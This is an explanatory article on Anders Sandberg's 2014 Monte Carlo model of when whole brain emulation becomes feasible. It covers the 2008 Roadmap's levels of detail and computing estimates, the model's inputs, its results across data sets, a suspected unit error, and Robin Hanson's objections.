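# Anders Sandberg's Monte Carlo model of when whole brain emulation becomes feasible

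## Brain emulation and the dates estimated in 2008

Whole brain emulation (WBE), informally called uploading, is a hypothetical technology in which a computer model built from a detailed scan of a particular brain reproduces that brain's functions. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that researchers had made meaningful progress only with small animals such as roundworms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), a short working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates when the first human emulation might become feasible. Much of its raw material comes from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a longer report by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that is usually called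 the Roadmap.

### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing. A program that emulates an obsolete computer reproduces what its processor and memory did with the stored bits, but leaves out the underlying electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. In their sense, a simulation copies outward results, while an emulation copies the internal chain of causes that leads to those results, at some suitable level of description.

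Sandberg and Bostrom also define emulation strictly. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It counts as an emulation only if F equals f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A copy of a brain probably cannot meet this standard, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Since brains work despite being noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, under which a model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

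Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

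Ordinary brain imaging has a similar limit. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people. Functional MRI, one of the project's methods, tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. Such a "digital twin" would therefore be a simulation in the 2008 sense, even if it predicted new recordings well.

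Brain emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan and run the resulting model. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly envisage scanning a dead brain by chemically fixing it, slicing it very thin and imaging the slices under a microscope. Interpretation means tracing the neurons through the images, finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identifying cell types and estimating how each part behaves. Running the model takes memory, processing power, a simulated or robotic body, and an environment for it to act in.

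In principle, a brain can be emulated without knowing how it produces thought, given a full list of its parts and the local rules by which each changes from moment to moment. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the method as copying biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it. Some understanding is still needed, because a team has to know which data matter and be able to deduce function from structure. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this deduction as one of their main uncertainties, because electron microscopy, the only method in 2008 that could resolve synapses, reveals little of their chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the problem unsolved, and their list of capabilities includes recording the activity of living brains.

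### The Oxford workshop and the levels of detail

The Roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants worked in fields including computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. One was the economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote a book about a society of emulations. They focused on what would have to exist before emulation became feasible, and left out philosophy of mind and ethics.

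When whole brain emulation becomes feasible depends heavily on how much detail a model must contain. One participant, John Fiala, proposed a scale of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven levels of emulation. Level 1 consists of functional modules, as in classic AI, and level 2 of brain regions and their connections. Level 3 averages the activity of populations of neurons. Level 4, the spiking neural network, represents every neuron and synapse separately, and neurons fire individually. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks their ion channels, currents and voltages. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, level 10 single molecules and level 11 quantum interactions. Finer detail makes the required science simpler, because basic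 mechanics is better understood than the workings of a brain region, but it requires far more computing power.

Emulation is practical only if the modeller can stop somewhere on this scale. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level, larger and slower processes are no longer sensitive to the details of smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore electric currents. Nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without also following the small eddies, because turbulence has no such separation. Whether the brain has it was an open question. A plausible cut-off lies at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry. But experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can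 at least sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists above the finest scales.

In an informal poll at the workshop on what resolution emulation would require, the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought some elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Participants also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres for levels 4 to 6.

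This is weak evidence about how much biological detail an emulation needs, and much depends on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation probably find it more tractable than most neuroscientists would. There was little other evidence, though, and there still isn't much: Zanichelli and colleagues describe the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

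### From a level to a year

To turn a level into a date, Sandberg and Bostrom first estimated how much computing a human brain would take at that level. They multiplied the number of entities in the model by the operations each entity needs per time-step and by the number of time-steps per second, which gave a speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). They then extended the historical trend in computing prices to find when one million dollars would buy that speed. In his 2014 acknowledgments, Sandberg credited Toby Ord, another workshop participant, with originally suggesting that the earliest date be found from the point where rising computing power meets a fixed requirement.

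They used two trends. Prices of ordinary commodity computers, which they had in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and converted to FLOPS, gave

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 (t − 2007) / 5.6)

where t is the year and an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. This amounts to a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years. Supercomputers had been improving faster, tenfold every 3.7 years, largely because builders kept adding processors. For the levels that the poll favoured, the results were as follows.

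| Level | Entities | Operations per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOPS needed | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ (10¹⁶ compartments × 100 metabolites) | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

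Level 5, for example, requires 10²² FLOPS, which is 9.6 factors of ten more than the roughly 2.3 × 10¹² FLOPS of commodity computing that a million dollars bought in 2007. At 6.4 years per factor of ten, the wait is 61 years, which gives 2068. A billion dollars buys a thousand times as much computing, which brings the date forward by 19.1 years on the commodity trend and 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend. Memory hardly matters by comparison, because Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough of it for levels 4 and 5 by 2019.

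At level 4 the printed factors multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the stated demand, though a factor of ten delays the date by only four to six years. The supercomputer column has a larger problem. Its dates fit a machine costing about 100 million dollars, the price of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which Sandberg and Bostrom used to calibrate the trend. For one million dollars their own formula gives about 2026, 2041 and 2052. Subtracting the full 11.1 years from the printed dates therefore counts most of the saving twice.

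Sandberg and Bostrom drew the rough conclusion that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. This holds on the supercomputer trend even after the correction, but on the commodity trend it holds only for a project with about a billion dollars to spend, which would reach emulation in 2049.

The computing demands also vary widely, growing by a factor of ten million from level 4 to level 6, and this accounts for most of the spread in the dates. Other estimates tend to be lower. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, surveyed a group of them that count signals passing through synapses and found values from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. However, Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, which a machine could do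 without reproducing a particular person's brain.

### What the dates leave out

Each of these dates is the year in which someone could afford the hardware to run an emulation, supposing that a scan and a working model already existed. Sandberg and Bostrom dated only the hardware because computing has a mass market and decades of price data. The work specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes of tissue or inferring a synapse's behaviour from its image, had few researchers and weak commercial backing, and they thought it the hardest to forecast.

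The dates also assume that the price trend continues for decades, though Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to break eventually. They cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, which found that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines and put the likely limit of the technology foreseeable at the time at 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPS. Levels 5 and 6 require more computing power than that, so their dates depend on some successor to the chips of 2008.

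Even if the trend continues unbroken, its slope is uncertain. The commodity formula uses a middle value of 5.6 years, but Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7. Using the ends of that range moves the date for level 5 from 2068 to 2045 or 2102. The Roadmap's table gives only one year for each combination of level and trend, from 2008 for level 3 on a supercomputer to 2201 for level 10 on commodity machines, and it gives no probabilities.

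Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the consequences of emulation depend on which capability arrives last. If it is computing power, emulations of smaller brains come first, and society has time to get used to the prospect of human ones. The more slowly hardware improves, the more time it has. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so at any given level of emulation, a mouse emulation becomes affordable 19 years before a human one on the commodity trend and 11 years before on the supercomputer trend. A macaque has 14% as many synapses, so the gaps are only five and three years.

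If computers are already fast enough and the last missing piece is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling, then once that piece is in place even a small project might go quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people, which could take society by surprise. Scanning can also be late because there are too few microscopes, even if they are good enough. The timing then depends on funding, so governments or investors have more control over it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that computing power and the funding of large scanning facilities were most likely to cause delays, which suggests that society would have some warning, but they had no way to put odds on this guess.

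A Monte Carlo simulation supplies such odds. The modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, calculates the result, and repeats this until the results form a distribution. The method is standard in measurement science, where *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), treats the resulting distribution as a description of what is known about a quantity, given what is known about the inputs. Applied to emulation, the method replaces the table of single years with a spread of possible dates and a share of scenarios for each bottleneck, though both are only as good as the guesses used as inputs.

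## How the 2014 model produces an arrival date

Sandberg treats a human emulation as feasible once four conditions hold. Computers must be powerful enough to simulate the brain in sufficient detail, and some project must have the money to buy that much computing power. Scanning technology must be able to capture at least one human brain at the same level of detail, and neuroscientists must know enough to turn the scan into a model that runs. The first two conditions together give a date for hardware, and the other two give dates for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives on the latest of these three dates.

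Sandberg could not predict any of the conditions with much certainty, so he applied the Monte Carlo method to them, using a Matlab program that generates 100,000 scenarios. The program models only overall abilities, so it doesn't matter whether the computers use silicon or a more exotic technology. He fitted the computing trend to historical data, but says that most of the other inputs are his own guesses.

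### The hardware date

Each scenario starts with a level of detail, R, on the Roadmap's eleven-level scale. The right level is the one where scale separation occurs, but nobody knows which level that is. Sandberg draws R from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5), with a spread of one level. He bases this on the consensus at the 2007 workshop.

If the draws follow a bell curve centred exactly on level 5, and each draw is rounded to a whole level, about 38% of scenarios need level 5, 24% each need levels 4 and 6, and 6% each need levels 3 and 7. Fewer than one in a hundred need level 8 or beyond, although two people in the workshop poll thought some detail of this kind might be needed. Because the spread is so narrow, the model gives little weight to the possibility that the informal poll was wrong.

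The level fixes the computing demand, C:

C = N(R) × g(R)

Sandberg and Bostrom used the same multiplication, with N(R) as the number of entities and g(R) as the processing power each one needs. Their figure for level 5 is equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ MIPS. Sandberg again leaves memory out of the calculation.

Next comes the budget for computing, B, which lies between a million and a billion dollars:

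B = 10^u, with u uniform between 6 and 9

The logarithm of the budget is uniform, so a project is as likely to have between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Half of all budgets fall below about $32 million. Sandberg also calls this a truncated exponential distribution, a term that normally means a different curve, but he specifies that the logarithm is uniform. The ends of the range match the two prices in the Roadmap's tables. He offers no further argument for the range, and suggests that data on real research funding could improve it.

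The program then needs M(t), the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off, to computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He argues that any long extrapolation must include a slowdown, if only because physics limits what a computer can do. One limit he cites, from the physicist Seth Lloyd, is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores its bits in single atoms.

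Sandberg has a physical reason to assume a ceiling on computing per dollar, but he gets its height from the fitted curve. By 2100, nearly all the curves have flattened noticeably. A dollar then buys 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS in the median scenario, with a 90% interval from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶. At the top of that interval, one dollar would buy as much computing as three trillion kilograms of Lloyd's atomic hardware. At the bottom, a project with a million dollars could not run a level 5 emulation in real time.

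The curves differ because each scenario uses a different version of the data. If the dataset has N points, the program draws N points from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some points therefore appear two or three times, and on average a little over a third don't appear at all. The program then fits a sigmoid to these points. Sandberg describes this as based on jackknife sampling, but statisticians call it the bootstrap. The jackknife usually leaves out one observation at a time.

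Resampling measures how much the fitted curve depends on which computers happen to be in the data. It gives little information about whether the future will follow the same kind of curve as the past. For example, in the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a single exponential to decades of computer prices, and the bootstrap gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for a tenfold improvement. But when they fitted separate 20-year stretches of the same data, the results clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years. In 2014 Sandberg acknowledged that uncertainty about the computing trend should grow over the long run, and that the fit needed newer processor data.

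With the demand, the budget and the curve in hand, the hardware date is the year in which the project can afford enough computing:

M(T_hardware) × B = C

Some curves level off below the demand. Those scenarios have no hardware date, and Sandberg leaves them out of the median arrival year.

### The scanning and neuroscience dates

The other two dates both count from the start of serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains, which Sandberg places somewhere in the 30 years after 2014. By this he means a shift from exploratory scans of small pieces of tissue to more industrial work aimed at entire brains. He does not count the large neuroscience projects already running by 2014, such as the BRAIN project in the United States and the European Union's Human Brain Project.

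Sandberg regards scanning as basically engineering, and expects it to take about as long as the effort to sequence the human genome, roughly a decade. The formula is

T_scanning = T_start + |S|, where S is normal with mean 10 years and standard deviation 10 years

The vertical bars mean that a negative draw loses its minus sign. About 16% of draws are negative, and making them positive raises the average scanning time from 10 years to about 11.7. In roughly a quarter of scenarios, scanning takes less than five years from the start of serious research. In about one in twenty it takes less than a year, which is hard to believe for a project that must first build its facilities. Only about 2% of scenarios take more than 30 years, fewer than one might expect. Sandberg wanted to check the estimate against other projects that had scaled up a measurement technology.

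For neuroscience he uses a much broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years:

T_neuroscience = T_start + D, where D is the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a running model

This work combines computer vision, laboratory experiments and ways of checking the resulting models. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on funding, luck, skill and whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit a reality they do not yet know. He argues that the time taken to solve similar problems is no help, because by the time anyone knows enough about this problem to tell which others are similar, it is too late for the comparison to be useful. This is less of a problem for scanning, where the task is to do on a large scale what microscopes already do on a small one.

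The wide spread fairly reflects that problem, but it also means that very little evidence supports the neuroscience date. Sandberg suggests that breaking scan interpretation into smaller parts might reduce the uncertainty.

### The latest of the three

The last step is a single line:

T_WBE = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Taking the latest date gives a later answer than estimating an average date for each technology and picking the latest average, because a technology that arrives early cannot make up for one that arrives late. Suppose that three technologies each have an even chance of arriving in 2040 or 2060, independently of one another. The average date for each is 2050. But all three arrive in 2040 in only one case out of eight, and in the other seven at least one arrives in 2060. On average, the full set is therefore ready in the middle of 2057.

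The effect shrinks when the dates move together. If the three technologies in this example always arrived in the same year, the average would return to 2050. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so a ten-year delay in starting pushes both back by ten years. This link is fairly weak. If every start year is equally likely and the neuroscience time varies by the full 30 years, the correlation between the two dates is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean they always moved together. The start date doesn't affect whether scanning or neuroscience finishes later, since it shifts both equally. It does affect whether they finish before the hardware is ready, because the hardware date is drawn separately.

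A worked example, meant only as an illustration, shows how the parts of the model fit together. To keep the arithmetic simple, it replaces the sigmoid with a plain exponential, using Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007 and a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years. The research times are arbitrary.

If the program draws level 5, which needs 10¹⁶ MIPS, and a budget of $30 million, the project needs about 3.3 × 10⁸ MIPS per dollar. This is 8.5 factors of ten above the 2007 level. Each factor of ten takes 5.6 years, so the hardware arrives 48 years later, in about 2055. Research starts in 2029, halfway through the 30-year window. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2041, while neuroscience takes 25 and is ready in 2054. Hardware arrives last, so emulation becomes feasible in 2055.

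With a budget of a billion dollars, the same project would need only 10⁷ MIPS per dollar, a level reached in about 2046, nine years sooner. But the neuroscience is not ready until 2054, so a budget 33 times as large brings emulation forward by only one year. Any budget above about $40 million would have the same effect.

The level of emulation affects the hardware date more than the budget does. The dates below are for the three levels favoured at the workshop and assume the same exponential trend.

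| Level | $1 million | $30 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 2041 | 2032 | 2024 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2063 | 2055 | 2046 |
| 6, metabolome | 2080 | 2072 | 2063 |

These dates are a little earlier than the Roadmap's dates for its commodity trend, because the example treats a MIPS as a million FLOPS instead of using the Roadmap's conversion. Moving from the smallest budget to the largest makes the date 17 years earlier, and moving from level 5 to level 4 makes it 22 years earlier. If the neuroscience is ready in 2054, it determines the arrival date at level 4 whatever the budget, while hardware determines it at level 6.

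### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that emulation is possible. It might not be, for instance if brains are not computable or if no scan can capture the relevant data. Sandberg says that nobody can estimate the probability that emulation is impossible, and that this probability does not affect the arrival date if emulation is feasible. The second point is correct because the model's dates are conditional on feasibility, so someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that emulation is possible would have to multiply the model's probability for any given year by 0.6 to get an overall probability.

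The model's budget covers only computers, so a project with a million dollars for computing scans a brain as quickly as one with a billion. Sandberg notes that a limit on spending for scanning might be worth adding. The omission is significant because the Roadmap identifies funding for scanning facilities as a concern.

The model also leaves the cost of electricity out of the budget. Including it would have required a forecast of energy prices. Sandberg did estimate how much energy emulations would use, by fitting the same kind of curve to the historical energy efficiency of computers. He sampled the energy curves independently of the hardware curves, although he thought rapid progress in one would probably go with rapid progress in the other.

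Both of these omissions make the dates too early. Two others probably make them too late. Better scans would probably speed up neuroscience, and better neuroscience would help people build better scanners, but in the model neither affects the other. Sandberg says a later version should perhaps include this feedback. The model also requires an emulation to run in real time. One that runs at a tenth of normal speed needs a tenth of the computing power, which on the exponential above would make the hardware date 5.6 years earlier. In the $30 million example, emulation would arrive only a year earlier, because the neuroscience would not be ready before 2054. At level 6, where hardware is the bottleneck, it would arrive the full 5.6 years earlier.

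The model may also omit some requirements. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them and may miss bottlenecks in the rest. Since the arrival date is the latest of several dates, adding a requirement can delay it but not bring it forward. A simulated environment for the emulation would hardly matter, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing one would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, less than a ten-millionth of what the brain itself needs at level 5. They were more concerned about preparing the tissue, because a whole brain is far larger than the samples neuroscientists usually fix and slice, and the process can tolerate far less damage. In the 2014 model, any delay from tissue preparation has to fit within the ten years or so that Sandberg allows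 for scanning.

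## What the model found, and Hanson's objection

The forecast depends heavily on the computing data, which Sandberg changed between versions of the paper. For versions 1.0 and 1.1 he used data from a 2001 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, Nordhaus tracked the inflation-adjusted cost of a million standardized operations per second. With these data, a quarter of the successful scenarios reach emulation before 2047, half before 2059 and three quarters before 2074. The chance of success before 2040 is 10%.

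These percentages cover only the scenarios that succeed. In 51% of all scenarios, computing power per dollar levels off too low for any project ever to afford to run a brain. In the median scenario, a dollar in 2100 buys 6.4 × 10⁸ of Nordhaus's units. If one unit is worth about one MIPS, a project with $32 million, the middle of the budget range, can afford 2 × 10¹⁶ MIPS. That is twice the demand at level 5 but a five-hundredth of the demand at level 6.

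### The floor under computing costs

Robin Hanson had encouraged Sandberg to build the model and pressed him to finish the paper, but he objected to the shape of the computing curve. A sigmoid that levels off sets a permanent minimum cost for computing, and on Nordhaus's data costs come close to that minimum by about 2040. Hanson could accept that physics limits computers and that progress will slow down, but he found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling for good, especially at a level far above the cost of biological brains, which seem a long way from the best possible design. The model also keeps the largest budget at a billion dollars forever, which implies that the economy stops growing.

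Budget growth of 3% a year would barely change arrival dates in this century, because budgets would take 78 years to grow tenfold, while the computing demand rises ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6. But after a thousand years of such growth, a project could spend trillions of times as much, and many of the scenarios that "never" succeed would succeed eventually.

One reader replied to Hanson that the model implies only that brains may always be cheaper than computer copies of brains, because a copy uses so much computation on biological detail. Another kind of machine, the reader argued, might still do the same mental work cheaply. This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the cost of computing should stop falling.

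Another suggestion was to join several exponentials, with slow growth before 1940, faster growth after it and an uncertain third rate in the future. Sandberg tried this and found that a curve that may bend after the last data point can turn in any direction without fitting the data any worse. The best available assumption would then be that the latest growth rate continues forever, which he found unsatisfactory. He thought it might work better to ask experts how far computing can go and base the sigmoid's ceiling on their answers.

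Sandberg is right that past prices cannot show where a future bend will come, but they cannot show where his sigmoid's ceiling is either, since it also lies beyond the data. In version 1.2 he kept the sigmoid but conceded that a minimum cost per operation is "not obviously true", because a rich enough civilization could afford vast resources. He also added a variant without this minimum.

### New data and a new curve

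For version 1.2, Sandberg switched to the data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The table compares the results. Its dates and bottlenecks cover only successful scenarios.

| | Nordhaus data, sigmoid | Koh and Magee data, sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter succeed before | 2047 | 2053 | 2101 |
| Half succeed before | 2059 | 2064 | 2115 |
| Three quarters succeed before | 2074 | 2080 | 2129 |
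| Chance before 2040 | 10% | 2.4% | not given |
| Hardware never good enough | 51% | 20% | 0% |
| Hardware arrives last | 32% | 56% | usually |
| Scanning arrives last | 17% | 8% | rarely |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 51% | 35% | rarely |

The new data raised the median ceiling on computing per dollar about a trillionfold, but the median arrival date became five years later. One reason is that the Nordhaus curves rise sooner, although they level off lower. The other is that the median excludes scenarios that fail. Scenarios that require a very detailed model tend to fail when the ceiling is low, so a larger share of the successes on Nordhaus's data are emulations that need less computing and therefore arrive earlier.

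The chance of emulation by a given date is lower when failed scenarios are counted. In version 1.2, 80% of scenarios eventually succeed, half of them before 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40%. With Nordhaus's data, the chance by 2059 is about 25%. Half of all scenarios in version 1.2 succeed by the early 2070s, but with Nordhaus's data only 49% ever succeed.

Sandberg warns against treating the 20% failure rate as a serious bound on the probability of emulation. He says it follows from current guesses in computational neuroscience and current trends in computing. Hanson's objection is a good reason to heed this warning. The same caution applies to the median, because the same curves determine which scenarios it includes.

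The bottleneck figures have the same problem, because they leave out the failed scenarios, all of which are held up by hardware. With those included, hardware is the obstacle in 67% of scenarios on Nordhaus's data and 65% in version 1.2, while neuroscience accounts for 25% and 28%. Leaving out the failures explains almost all of the apparent change in the most common bottleneck, from neuroscience on the old data to hardware on the new. Sandberg calls the bottleneck percentages highly model-dependent.

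An exponential grows without limit, so computing power eventually meets any demand and every scenario succeeds. Still, the median date for emulation moves later, to 2115, because an exponential has a single growth rate for the whole period. Sandberg explains that it follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. His sigmoid can steepen before it flattens, so it captures that progress and projects some of it forward.

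We therefore can't tell from this result how much the floor matters, because Sandberg removed the floor and slowed the growth at the same time, and the slower growth had the larger effect on the dates. A fairer test of Hanson's objection would start with the recent growth rate and let it decline without reaching zero. Sandberg notes that any exponential steeper than his would make hardware available sooner, so scanning and neuroscience would determine more of the dates. Those inputs have the least evidence behind them, so the forecast dates would be more uncertain as well as earlier.

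Sandberg says that other data and other curves do not drastically change his conclusions. This is fair for the change of data, but hard to accept for the change of curve. Switching from the sigmoid to the exponential moves the median by 51 years, while the middle half of the successful scenarios spans only 27 or 28 years in each version. Someone who looks only at the spread in version 1.2 will therefore badly underestimate how uncertain the date is.

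### A possible error in the units

Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with the proteome level (level 7, where the emulation includes proteins). But Sandberg and Bostrom put that level at 10²⁶ FLOPS, or about 10²⁰ MIPS, which is ten million times less. If Sandberg's 2014 figure is really in FLOPS, the gap shrinks to about tenfold.

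This could be a slip in one sentence, or the program may have treated demands in FLOPS as if they were in MIPS, which would overstate the computing power needed for every brain by a factor of a million. Two other results in version 1.2 fit the second explanation.

One is the failure rate. Only 5% of the computing curves are below 1.3 × 10⁹ MIPS per dollar in 2100. Even at that price, a $32 million project could afford 4 × 10¹⁶ MIPS, four times the demand at level 5. Assuming that the exponents of the ceilings follow a bell curve on each side of the median, a rough calculation over all the levels gives a failure rate of about 5%. With demands a million times higher, it gives about 19%, close to the 20% that Sandberg reports.

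The exponential fit is the other possible cause of the delay. For level 5 to become affordable on a middling budget in 2115, starting from 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007, computing would have to improve tenfold only every 13 years, which is slower than the range of 3.5 to 8.7 years that Sandberg and Bostrom gave. If the demands were a million times higher, the implied rate would be tenfold every 7.4 years, which is within that range. A fitted line that ran far below actual prices in 2007 could also explain some of the delay.

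The Nordhaus results fit less well. For them, the same rough calculation gives a failure rate of about 40% with the correct units and 75% with the inflated demands, and the reported 51% is closer to 40%. The error is therefore only suspected, but checking the original program could settle the question. If the error is real, the hardware dates in version 1.2 are too late, probably by decades, and neuroscience would be the bottleneck more often than the published 35%.

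### Overshoot and warning time

The arrival date alone doesn't determine how disruptive emulation would be. Sandberg also calculates the overshoot, meaning the number of real-time emulations that a million dollars of hardware can run when emulation first arrives:

overshoot = 10⁶ × M(T_WBE) / C

He chose a million dollars because an emulation begins to compete economically with a human worker at about that price. If hardware arrives last, the project can only just afford one emulation, so M × B = C and the overshoot is 10⁶ / B. It ranges from 0.001 for a billion-dollar project to 1 for a million-dollar one.

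If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers will have had time to become much cheaper than emulation requires. Suppose that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years from 1 MIPS in 2007, and that the neuroscience is ready in 2090. A million dollars would buy enough computing for one level 5 emulation in 2063 and about 66,000 in 2090. If level 4 is enough, the 2090 figure is about 660 million. The owner could instead run fewer emulations faster, to the extent that a brain's workings can be computed in parallel.

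The overshoot is below 1,000 in the densest half of Sandberg's scenarios, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth, more than a million emulations for every person alive. Hardware arrives last in 56% of successful scenarios, so fewer than one in five fall between one emulation and several billion. Emulation therefore tends to start with either a single expensive machine or an almost unlimited workforce.

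Sandberg is unsure how plausible the extreme cases are. They occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after a long period of progress in hardware. Some also depend on computing curves that rise past known physical limits, so the far end of the tail deserves little weight. The tail is smaller with Nordhaus's data, and overshoots are generally mild with the exponential fit. But the example for 2090 shows that a large overshoot doesn't require an extreme curve.

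Scenarios with a large overshoot may also give little warning, because they lack the long wait for hardware during which animal emulations would appear first. If neuroscience is the last technology to arrive, Sandberg expects that society may see no apparent progress and stop paying attention before the breakthrough. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains may become the templates for many emulations.

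Success also tends to come earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. This is partly because the model assumes that serious research starts within 30 years, and partly because the hardware only just becomes good enough in a group of very late scenarios. Early scenarios vary widely in how much computing they need, because success can come early through a simple brain, a well-funded project, fast research or luck with hardware. Later scenarios more often involve brains that take a lot of computing to emulate.

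### Energy

In most scenarios, an emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in a few it needs more than the world's electricity production. Sandberg concludes that energy could hold back emulation, especially in early scenarios where hardware is the bottleneck. He sampled hardware separately from energy efficiency, so some of the extreme cases combine very cheap computers with very energy-inefficient ones. If the model's computing demands are a million times too high, its energy figures are too high by the same factor.

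Physics also limits how little energy an emulation can use. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A level 5 emulation performs 10²² operations per second, so if each operation erased a single bit, it would need at least 29 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses. Real floating-point operations erase many bits, and level 6 needs a thousand times as many operations.

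After 2050, more of Sandberg's efficiency curves approach or pass the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Progress must then slow unless engineers build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Cooling helps little, because going from 300 to 3 kelvin lowers the limit only a hundredfold and refrigeration takes energy. In scenarios where neuroscience comes late and efficiency keeps improving, emulations need very little power, which makes a large surplus of computing capacity easier to use.

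### The Age of Em

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society in which ems, his name for working human brain emulations, do almost all the work. In the opening chapters, he guesses that ems will be the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale, and that they will arrive "within roughly a century or so". The book's reference list includes version 1.2 of Sandberg's paper, but Hanson does not present this date as a result of the model.

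Hanson arrives at a similar period through a separate argument from economic history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry, and that each era lasted seven to ten doublings. If the pattern holds, a new and much faster era will begin within the next century or so. Hanson admits that he is extrapolating from a few data points that nobody understands well. His argument also gives no particular reason to expect that emulation will start the new era.

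Hanson's technical requirements match Sandberg's closely. In an interview for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he listed affordable computing, scans fine enough to capture a brain's structure and chemistry, and a model of how each type of brain cell handles signals. He expects people to see the transition coming if computing or scanning is the last to be ready, but not if cell models are. Many groups would take part if computing came last, while the other two cases would favour a few.

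But Sandberg's date is the year of the first human emulation, which may cost a billion dollars to run, while Hanson's em era starts only when ems are cheap enough to displace people from most jobs. If hardware is the bottleneck, the price must first fall a thousandfold to a million dollars, which takes about 17 years at a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, the first working em may already be cheap enough. Hanson (2023), in *What if cheap emulations*, still suggested that the era could begin in the next century.

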